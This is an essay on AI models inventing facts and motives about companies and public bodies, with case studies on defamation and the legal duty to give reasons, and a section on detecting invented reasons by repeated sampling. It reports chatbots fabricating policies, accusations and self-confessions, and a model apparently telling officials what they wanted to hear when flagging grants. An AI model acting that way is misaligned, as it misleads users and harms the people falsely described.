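In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing code, kept getting logged out when they switched devices. When one user asked why, a support bot called "Sam" replied by email that "one device per subscription" was a core security feature, eWeek reported. No such policy existed. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized and blamed the logouts on a bug in how the software managed sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

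This case is the closest of the four to a confabulated explanation, because the logouts were real and the bot said they were for security. But nobody at Cursor had decided to log users out, so the bot also presented a software fault as a deliberate choice. Fortune reported a wave of cancellations. Some of those customers might have left over the logouts alone, but those who believed the email had no reason to wait for a fix.

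In the Australian case, a group of accounting academics used Google's Bard chatbot to support a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into the consulting industry. The submission falsely accused KPMG of two cases of misconduct, which one academic had got from Bard after only a week of using it (Cyber Daily, *Researchers apologise to big 4 consultancy firms for false AI-based accusations*, 2023). The inquiry published the claims under parliamentary privilege (*Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI*). This privilege generally protects such material from defamation suits. The academics apologised unreservedly to the firms (The Guardian, *Australian academics apologise for false AI-generated allegations against big four consultancy firms*, 2023). They had been arguing for Parliament to break up the firms. If Parliament had done so partly because of Bard's claims, invented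 facts would have been among its actual reasons.

Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024 its employees found that AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general. The company's complaint, filed with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), discusses the four pages that Google cited. One was the attorney general's announcement of a 2022 lawsuit, which lists ten other parties and never mentions Wolf River. The model seems to have attached that lawsuit and its grounds to a company that was not part of it. The grounds probably made the error more damaging, because they added the accusation that Wolf River had tricked homeowners into signing contracts with hidden fees.

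Wolf River told Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract in March 2025, even though Wolf River's chief executive had assured them that the claims were false. These are the company's own figures, and no court has tested them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. The post, on a blog written mostly by law professors, describes the case as much stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business.

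In August 2025, Grok published a post on X that listed Campact, a German campaign group, among organizations that supposedly relied on state funding. Campact objected, saying it received no state money, directly or indirectly. The regional court in Hamburg, LG Hamburg (2025), ordered xAI to stop making the claim and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, a law firm's summary, lists the status of the case as unknown. The false claim was about Campact's funding rather than its motives, but it could easily lead readers to conclude that the group campaigns to please the government.

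There is much less documented harm to public bodies than to firms. The answers about Wolf River misreported what an attorney general's office had done, but the lawsuit is over the company's losses.

An error can also harm the organization that a model names as its source. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reported the results of a BBC survey of 2,000 UK adults about AI summaries of news. While 36% thought AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, 23% thought news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even if an AI summary caused the error. When the question was worded differently, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible. The BBC has an interest in showing that AI companies damage its reputation, and the survey did not ask about minutes or judgments.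 But a council might similarly take some of the blame if a chatbot gave a reason for its decision and linked to minutes that don't contain that reason.

### Why a motive is harder to sue over than a fact

To win a defamation case, a claimant generally needs a statement that harmed their reputation and that a court can treat as a claim of fact. It is easy to check whether the attorney general sued Wolf River, but it may be harder to check why a company closed a warehouse.

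In the US, the leading case on fact and opinion is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), about a newspaper column suggesting that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Supreme Court held that a claimant can sue over a statement worded as an opinion if it implies a factual claim that can be proved false, such as an accusation of perjury. But in *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf* (1993), a case about a history book, a federal appeals court held that anyone may speculate about a person's motives from the known facts of their behavior. A writer who gives the facts and then guesses at the motive is therefore fairly safe, because readers can judge the guess for themselves.

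The wording makes a big difference, as these hypothetical statements about a company show.

| Statement | What the company could try to disprove |
|---|---|
| "The company closed the warehouse a month after its workers joined a union, so it may have wanted to punish them." | The closure and the order of events |
| "The company closed the warehouse to punish its workers for joining a union." | The motive, or the evidence that readers would assume lies behind the claim |
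| "Emails show that the company closed the warehouse to punish its workers for joining a union." | The existence and content of the emails |

The second statement is the typical confabulated explanation. Because it presents the motive as known, a court might find that it implies undisclosed evidence, which would make it riskier than a columnist's open guess. Motive can in principle be proved, and courts rule on it fairly often, as the Supreme Court did when it considered whether race had influenced the zoning decision in Arlington Heights. But the company would have to produce evidence of what its managers were thinking, and it might not want to hand over their emails.

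The Defamation Act 2013 provides a defense of honest opinion in English law. It applies if the statement is an opinion, it indicates at least in general terms what it is based on, and an honest person could have held that opinion on the basis of a fact that existed at the time. Claims about motive can qualify. In *Branson v Bower* (2001), decided under an earlier version of the defense, the Court of Appeal treated a journalist's remarks on Richard Branson's motives for bidding to run the National Lottery as comment rather than fact. A business suing in England must also show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss, which may be difficult if an invented motive merely makes the firm look greedy.

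The honest opinion defense in the Defamation Act 2013 is poorly suited to a chatbot's output. It fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and a company that runs a chatbot usually has no opinion about why another firm closed a warehouse. The Act has a separate rule for publishing another person's opinion, but a chatbot is probably not a person for this purpose. No English court seems to have decided the point.

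German courts treat states of mind as "inner facts", which a claimant can in principle prove or disprove. The Munich regional court explained this in LG München I (2026), a ruling on AI Overviews that linked two publishing companies to scams. One statement the court banned was that the publishers often changed their names and web addresses *in order to* make them harder to identify. The court classed the whole statement, including this claim about motive, as an assertion of fact, although it did not discuss the motive separately.

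The outcome for each claim depended on who had to prove it. Because the claim about changing names could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to provide evidence that it was true, and couldn't. The court considered a statement that the publishers worked with a debt collector less damaging, so the publishers had to provide evidence that it was false. They had not, so the court did not ban it. On this approach, a German firm could win a case over a disgraceful motive in a model's output even if nobody knew its real one. It would probably lose if the stated motive was ordinary, such as saving money.

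The court accepted that calling the publishers' business practices dubious was an opinion, but banned the statement anyway because it rested largely on a false link to other companies. A conclusion that readers can recognize as conjecture generally counts as opinion too, so hedges such as "likely" can matter legally.

### Why public bodies largely cannot sue

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned a $500,000 award to L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, who supervised the police. Sullivan had sued over a newspaper advertisement that did not name him but made some false claims about how the police treated civil rights protesters. The Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It also refused to treat impersonal criticism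 of the government as an attack on the official in charge, and noted that American law did not allow libel suits on behalf of government itself.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reached a similar result in *Derbyshire County Council v Times Newspapers* (1993). The council had sued over Sunday Times articles about its pension fund. The judges held that democratically elected bodies must be open to uninhibited criticism and that the threat of a libel suit would discourage it. They left individual councillors free to sue if an article damaged their own reputations.

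Suppose a chatbot invents the claim that a council's library committee closed a branch to punish a neighborhood for its votes. The committee couldn't sue in either country. A member might be able to if readers would think the claim was about that member, which is more plausible for a committee of five than for a parliament. If the chatbot instead said the chair closed the branch to help a friend who wanted the land, the chair would have a much better case, because the claim identifies one person and suggests corruption. In the US, the chair would still have to prove actual malice.

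Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, but he later dropped the matter. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) covers his dispute and five others. The false claim was about Hood's past, not his motives for any decision he made as mayor.

### Do disclaimers and knowledge protect the operator?

American and German courts have so far treated disclaimers differently. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT can be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. It also found no evidence of negligence or actual malice.

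Other American cases have got past the first stage, including one against Google by James Keene, an author. He alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Google pointed to its disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and treated whether the disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. That leaves open whether a disclaimer that did appear would protect Google.

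The German courts gave disclaimers much less weight. Google argued in Munich that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse its publisher. It added that the overviews had contained no sign of being unreliable and would be much less useful if people had to check every link. In Hamburg, the court noted that Grok described its own answers as based on facts, so users would give them extra weight. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported that Google would appeal the Munich decision, so that decision may not stand.

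An operator's knowledge matters most in the US, because actual malice depends on it. Google can't know in advance every sentence its models will produce, but it can learn from a complaint that a particular claim is false. Keene alleges that he complained several times from May 2025 and that false statements continued until late September 2026. The activist Robby Starbuck makes a similar argument in a case about invented accusations, including sexual assault, and says he first alerted Google in December 2023. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case and rejected Google's argument that he had not alleged enough to show actual malice. The court had to assume at this stage that his factual allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google acted with malice.

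Starbuck's case also includes what may be an invented corporate motive. He alleges that Google's chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google executives disagree politically. A model could easily produce such a confession without any information about the executives' intentions, much as Grok explained its own suspension. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that the judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to rule out so early in the case that the chatbot could understand its own programming. Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected, it seems rightly, that he was treating the chatbot as reliable on these points while accusing it of routinely making things up.

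A company can also be liable to its customers for what its chatbot tells them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a discount for bereaved travelers later. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The chatbot invented a policy, as happened at Cursor, but did not use it to explain a decision. A customer who canceled a useful subscription because of an invented reason might bring a similar claim, but would have to show a loss.

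### Should the law protect invented motives?

There is a good free-speech argument for leaving criticism of institutions' motives out of defamation law, because critics rarely have the documents that would prove their suspicions. In 2018, someone who suspected that Wilbur Ross's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was false could not have cited the internal records that later came out in court. If critics had to prove such suspicions before voicing them, many would stay silent, including those whose suspicions were correct.

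One reply is that a language model has no opinion to express. The Munich court argued something similar. It accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave this less weight because an algorithm had produced the statement and nobody had formed the view it expressed. The court saw AI Overviews mainly as a commercial service.

This reply is more convincing for private firms than for public bodies. The rule in *Derbyshire* protects the public's interest in open criticism of government, and people can benefit from criticism whether or not its author believes it. A chatbot might also be summarizing real people's opinions. If its operator were liable for every alleged motive it couldn't prove, the easiest precaution would be to stop the chatbot from mentioning criticism at all. Users then wouldn't learn, for example, that Mel Stride blamed the Chancellor for high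 interest rates.

A narrower rule could protect operators when a model attributes a claim about motive to a real critic or clearly marks it as a guess, but not when the model states the motive as fact without evidence. This would give operators a reason to keep the critic's name and the hedge in the model's answers. Even this rule would be risky for suits by public bodies, because a government could sue over careless wording to make chatbots avoid discussing its motives. The existing limits on such suits therefore seem worth keeping, especially since governments have other ways to respond.

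### Correction requests and published reasons

Asking the operator for a correction is cheaper than suing, but the results are uneven. In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and also sent their letter by email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews dropped the disputed text, and some warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

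That is a better correction than deletion, because it answers the false claim. But the court thought the original statements might return, since the overviews vary and Google had not signed a binding promise to stop. Keene's allegations, if true, show the same problem over a longer period. An operator can fix one answer without fixing the next, and readers who saw the original answer may never see the correction or may keep relying on what they read.

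Individuals in the EU can also use data protection law to ask a company to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. The Munich court confirmed that companies can't use this law, so a named official could make such a request about an invented motive even though their ministry could not. The official might find it hard to show that the motive is inaccurate, since their own word may be the only evidence.

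An institution can also defend itself through public statements and debate, as the judges in *Derbyshire* said of councils. A public reply works particularly well against an invented reason when it gives the real one, because people give up a false explanation more easily when they have another to replace it. Truell did this for Cursor by denying the policy and naming the bug.

Publishing the reasons with the decision is better still, because they are then available before a chatbot can invent its own. A council could put a short, dated statement of its reasons on the same page as the vote, where search tools are more likely to find both. This would not stop a model from misreporting the reasons, and some decisions involve personal or commercial information that an institution can't release. In those cases the institution can at least say that it is withholding its reasons and why, which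 gives a model something accurate to report.

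## What happens when a model writes an institution's own reasons?

Publishing reasons helps only if they are the real ones, and some institutions now use language models to write them. If a model drafts the minutes, the judgment or the refusal letter, a reason it invented can become part of the record. The usual way to catch an invented reason is to compare an answer with the record, but if another model later repeats this one, that check would confirm it.

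The kind of error depends on what the model does and when, as these hypothetical library closures show.

| What the model does | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes reasons people gave | Members discuss an unsafe roof, but the model's minutes give cost as the reason. | Confabulated explanation |
| Supplies a reason for a decision already taken | Members vote without discussion. The clerk asks a model to write up their reasons, and it blames falling visits. | Confabulated explanation |
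| Supplies false evidence before the decision | A model's briefing invents a fall in visits. Members believe it and vote to close. | Factual hallucination |

In the last case, "because members believed that visits had fallen" is a true explanation of the closure. Visits had not fallen, but members believed they had, and that belief influenced the vote.

### Minutes and meeting summaries

Note-taking tools usually transcribe speech and then have a language model summarize the transcript, so errors can enter at either stage. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The same year, the Associated Press reported that a University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings had found made-up text in eight of every ten transcripts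 he inspected.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. An hour contains 360 ten-second clips, so if each clip independently had a 1% chance of containing an invented phrase, about 97% of one-hour transcripts would contain at least one. Both figures describe older software, and most invented phrases wouldn't be reasons for a decision.

For the second stage, it is hard to find a published rate of how often summaries invent a decision, credit the wrong speaker or add a reason. The closest controlled comparison comes from software engineering, where developers often discuss their design decisions in public. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou et al., 2025) compared the reasons five models gave for decisions in 100 online discussions with the reasons human experts had given. About 27% of the models' arguments matched the experts' (precision),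 and the models produced between 63% and 72% of the experts' arguments (recall), depending on the prompting method.

So a typical list of ten arguments would include fewer than three that the experts had given. But the researchers judged about two thirds of the extra arguments helpful, and only 2% to 3% potentially misleading. A developer who wants advice would welcome them, but in the minutes of a meeting each would be a false report of what people had said. A tool with a good transcript should do much better, because it can copy the reasons. The experiment is closer to the case of the clerk who asks a model to write up reasons after a silent vote.

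Rules about what to record affect the risk. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American manual that many boards use, recommends that minutes record mainly what a meeting did, not what members said. A board that follows this advice publishes few reasons, so an invented one should stand out. In England, regulations from 2014 require council officers to keep a written record of certain decisions they make under delegated powers, including their reasons and any alternatives they rejected. This is better for the public, but somebody has to fill in the "reasons" section, and a model can always generate reasons to put there, whether or not they are the real ones.

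Members normally approve the minutes at their next meeting, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. They would probably notice a vote that was recorded incorrectly, but a reason that nobody mentioned and everybody finds sensible is easier to miss, especially weeks later.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and public projects. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that the officials who controlled them had no legal authority to do so. Her ruling describes in unusual detail how those officials used ChatGPT.

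Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending. NEH staff had already rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Fox wanted more grants to terminate, so he looked at those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI or supply the grant applications.

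ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and its explanation only summarized the project and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they offered insight into Jewish thought. McMahon suspected, but made no finding, that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox and Cavanaugh wanted and supplied it. That is plausible, since models often go along with what a question assumes.

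McMahon found that DOGE had used these "DEI rationales" to select grants for termination, along with keyword searches and whether the Biden administration had awarded the grant. But the lists of grants to cancel held about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, asked Fox to spare projects whose rationale made clear that they had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. ChatGPT's answer therefore seems to have made no difference for some grants, and it would be wrong to say that the government ended those grants because ChatGPT linked them to DEI.

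The recipients saw none of this. One version of the termination notice stated that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda, and cited an order to eliminate activities that the law didn't require. DOGE staff wrote the notice and typed McDonald's signature at the bottom. He testified that he hadn't known about the use of ChatGPT, and he disagreed with several of its rationales when lawyers showed them to him.

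The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision. None of them explained how officials had chosen which grants to terminate. After the court ordered it to search again, the government produced about 3,700 more. Without that order, anyone checking an explanation of the terminations would have had little more than the notice to check it against.

### A refusal letter in Canada

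In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working at McMaster University. According to Powell (2026), an immigration columnist, the refusal letter cited a mismatch in Adé's job duties as the reason. Adé's lawyer said the system had "hallucinated" her job description. The Toronto Star, quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, reported that the department also said in the letter that it had used generative AI to support processing, that an officer had verified the generated content, and that AI had not made or recommended the decision.

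Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, points out that the department compared her duties with a completely different occupation code from the one in her application. An officer could have made that mistake without any AI.

If a model did invent the duties, it matters whether it did so before or after the officer decided to refuse Adé. If the officer read the invented description, believed it and refused her because of it, the letter gave the officer's real reason, which rested on false evidence. If the officer had already decided and a model then wrote the letter, the stated reason was confabulated. Adé would have grounds to complain either way, but a correct job description could have changed the result only in the first case. Her lawyer said he would love to see what the officer saw, and that evidence could settle the question.

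It may be hard for applicants to get a court to act on such suspicions. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that Canadian courts won't overturn a refusal because of speculation about Chinook, an older processing tool that doesn't assess evidence. The applicant must show how the tool affected the decision. That rule is reasonable for a program that only displays files, but it is much harder to satisfy when the program may have written the reasons and the applicant has only the letter.

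The department's practice also seems to have changed quickly. The government told Parliament in November 2024 that it used no external generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). This doesn't rule out an internal tool, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, partly because of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. The force later gave the group a report that mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in November 2023. No such match took place, and the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

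It is tempting to conclude that a hallucination got the fans banned, but the dates don't support this.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 October | The group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale for excluding away fans. |
| 10 October | A police commander replied with a letter that included inaccurate claims about Amsterdam. |
| 16 October | The group decided on the ban after an oral briefing that did not repeat those claims. |
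| 24 October | The group reconsidered the ban, using a written report that repeated the claims and added the invented match. |

*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) established most of this sequence. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the police had exaggerated the Maccabi fans' part in the disorder and that confirmation bias had influenced their advice. The invented match first appeared eight days after the original decision, so it can't have caused that decision. But the chair described the 24 October meeting as a wholly fresh consideration, and the match was false evidence at that meeting.

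The letter of 10 October is harder to assess. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, some of the letter's questionable information also came from an AI search. The oral briefing on 16 October didn't repeat the letter's errors, but Cooke notes that the commanders would have had them in mind when they made their recommendation. AI-generated claims may therefore have contributed to the ban indirectly. Not every error came from a model. The chief constable later called the report's figure of 5,000 Dutch officers a "professional assumption", while the Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200.

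The chief constable, Craig Guildford, also gave the Home Affairs Committee two wrong accounts of where the West Ham claim came from. He blamed "social media scraping" in December and a Google search in January, then corrected himself in writing. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot.

Official summaries can also make the order of events unclear. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which is investigating Guildford and four others, wrote that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans. The IOPC may have meant the reconsideration of the ban. A model that relied on its statement alone would probably say the briefing caused the ban, although the group had decided on it a week before the briefing.

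### A government chatbot that contradicted the president

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched a chatbot on America.gov that answers questions from official sources, using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it soon contradicted the president. The chatbot answered that federal sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. It also used the name Department of Defense, although Trump had ordered the department rebranded as the Department of War.

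The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked about the election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer political questions. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) compared her colleagues' results and found that the next day the chatbot refused to answer some users and told others that Joe Biden had won. By the time her article appeared, she was again getting answers like those from the launch.

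Fortune's headline for Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) adds that the White House made the chatbot stop answering. The timing is suggestive and the claim may be true, but AFP's report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. Experts who spoke to Lotz offered other possibilities. Gemini and Grok might handle the same question differently, the chatbot might refuse a borderline question only some of the time, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

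The episode shows how hard it could be to identify a government's stated reason if a chatbot answers questions on the government's behalf. If someone asked America.gov why an agency had cut a program, the answer might come from the agency's documents, contradict the president and be different an hour later. A screenshot would prove that the government's website had displayed that reason, but not that any official had ever held it. The reported questions were mostly about facts, so the episode doesn't show that the chatbot invents reasons.

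### What does a duty to give reasons require?

Many public bodies must give reasons for decisions that affect people, though the rules vary by country and type of decision. In Britain, the leading statement of the standard is in *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that a reader can understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the main disputed issues. Canada's Supreme Court asks in *Vavilov* (2019) whether a decision is justified, transparent and intelligible.

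A language model can easily write reasons that look adequate, but it is much harder to tell whether they are genuine. In the grants case, McMahon quoted the Supreme Court's demand in the census case for "genuine justifications", which courts and the public can scrutinize. That demand is effective only if someone can compare the reasons with how officials made the decision, and most people who receive a refusal letter never see internal documents. The *Chenery* rule against defending a decision on new grounds doesn't help if the invented reason was in the original letter.

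Badly written reasons can be more useful than well-written ones when they reveal bias. In *Baker v Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted a junior immigration officer's notes as the reasons for a senior officer's refusal. The notes were so hostile to the applicant, a mother with mental illness, that the Court set the decision aside for apparent bias. If a model had turned those notes into a polite paragraph about immigration policy, the applicant might have lost.

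### Officials already use staff drafts and templates

Ministers and judges have never written everything they sign. Clerks draft judgments, civil servants draft letters, and offices reuse standard paragraphs. In *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a trial judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs from one side's written arguments. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment, and that a challenger had to show that the judge had not considered the issues.

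The reply is right that authorship isn't what matters, since human drafters can also invent reasons, as the search for a rationale in the census case showed. Templates have problems too. In Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, an immigration lawyer complains of generic refusals unrelated to the evidence her clients submitted. But readers can see that a generic paragraph is generic, whereas a model can add details that fit the particular case, which makes it look as if someone read the file. A clerk who drafts a judgment has usually discussed it with the judge and can answer questions about it later, while a model may have had only a spreadsheet cell to work from.

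Two American federal judges withdrew orders after their courts mistakenly published early drafts before anyone had done the usual review. Neals (2025), in New Jersey, explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. The resulting opinion included quotations that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025). Wingate (2025), in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order pausing a state law against diversity programs in public schools. The errors across the two orders included misquoted state law and fake quotations attributed to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

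Wingate says the mistakes did not affect his core legal reasoning or his judgment on the merits. He is in the best position to know, but he is not neutral. If he is right, he made the decision himself, but a model wrote part of the explanation that was public for three days. Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Senator Chuck Grassley had asked them to restore the originals to preserve the history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which he chairs. Both concerns seem reasonable, and publishing a clearly marked copy of each withdrawn order would address them.

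### When does adopting a drafted reason make it genuine?

A reason becomes official when someone with authority really adopts it, whoever wrote it. If a committee reads a model's paragraph and votes for it, that paragraph becomes the committee's stated reason. A name at the bottom of a document doesn't always count as adoption, as McDonald's typed signature shows.

Accepting a reason after a decision can't change what motivated the decision. Suppose a council officer refuses a permit because of a grudge, then asks a model for reasons and gets a good point about traffic. The officer may sincerely agree with the point, but it did not cause the refusal. If the officer had read the same point while still undecided and refused the permit because of it, traffic would be the true reason, even though it came from a model. The test is whether the person deciding gave the reason weight while the outcome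 was still open. The reason need not have been decisive, since people often have more than one.

This is hard to apply to a single letter, because an officer who signed a draft will usually say they agreed with it, but it is easier to apply to a whole office. Suppose officers review 1,000 drafted refusals and never change a result. The drafts might all be right, or the officers might not be reading them. The office could find out by adding 50 test files with an obvious false detail, such as duties from the wrong job, and stopping those letters before they were sent. If officers caught 45 of the errors, the claim that "an officer verified this" would have some support. If they caught only five, the office would have good reason to doubt that its officers had considered the reasons in its other letters.

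## How can an invented reason be detected and avoided?

The most dependable way to detect an invented reason is to look for it in the record and check who gave it. Asking a model the same question several times can expose an invented reason that changes between answers, but not one that the model repeats. Models could avoid many of these errors by attributing each reason to a source and stating when they have no source. Researchers have tested most detection methods on factual questions such as trivia, so nobody knows how well they work on institutions' reasons.

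The US interest-rate cut of July 2019 is useful for comparing the methods because its record is unusually full. On 31 July the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lowered its target range by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 2% and 2.25%. Its rate-setting committee voted 8–2 for the cut. In its announcement, the Federal Reserve (2019) gave two reasons: the effect of global developments on the economic outlook, and "muted inflation pressures". The minutes, released three weeks later, listed three: signs of a slowing economy, risk management and low inflation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Fed saw July rate cut as insurance for growth and inflation*.

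The Fed releases full transcripts about five years after its meetings. Those for 2020 appeared in January 2026 (Axios, *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response*, 2026). In the July 2019 transcript (Federal Reserve, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee*), Richard Clarida, who voted for the interest rate cut, pointed out that committee members had lowered their estimates of the neutral rate, which neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. This argument is missing from the announcement of the cut.

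President Trump had publicly attacked the Fed since 2018 for raising rates, so a model might also answer that the Fed cut its rate because of pressure from him.

### Ask the same question several times

The best-known detection method measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe three steps:

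1. Put the same question to the model ten times, with a temperature setting that lets the answers vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
3. Calculate the *semantic entropy*, a number that rises as the answers spread over more groups.

The simplest version of the formula is:

*SE* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives a result in units called nats.

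| How ten answers divide | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten give the same reason | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Four, three and three give different reasons | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) | 1.09 |
| Each gives a different reason | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |

A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Counting the answers works about as well, and anyone with access to a chatbot can do it. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the result by the highest possible value, so the 1.09 in the table becomes 1.09 / 2.30 = 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

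Semantic entropy can raise a false alarm when a decision has several real reasons, and it can miss an invented reason that is also a popular theory. Suppose ten answers about the Fed's cut cite slowing growth four times, low inflation three times and risk management three times. The semantic entropy is 1.09, which is high enough to look suspicious, although all three reasons are in the minutes. If all ten answers attribute the cut to Trump, the semantic entropy is 0, so the method does not flag them.

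Answers that list different numbers of reasons cause a similar problem. "Growth was slowing and inflation was low" implies "inflation was low", but the reverse isn't true, so the method puts these answers in separate groups. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year, and the method wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Splitting an answer into single claims and testing each one, as they did with GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, would probably help.

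Farquhar and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a method would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of tasks and models, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning. It is meant to catch "confabulations", which they define as arbitrary wrong answers that may change if the model is run again. They exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception.

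A model may invent a different reason each time it is asked, or it may repeat the same one. Grok's changing accounts of its suspension would probably have scored high on a measure of how much answers vary. An invented reason such as "The council closed the library to save money" might score 0 because the model gives it every time.

Consistent errors seem to be common. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten new samples. When models were at least 95% confident, agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing, scoring 0.535 for one small model and 0.516 for another. *BEACON* (2026) combines many signals of error. Semantic entropy was the most useful single signal but scored only 0.595 alone.

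*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from several models, so that the others can outvote one that keeps repeating an error. For many combinations of models, this worked substantially better than sampling a single model. Pooling may work less well on a famous theory about the Fed, because models trained on the same commentary could all repeat it.

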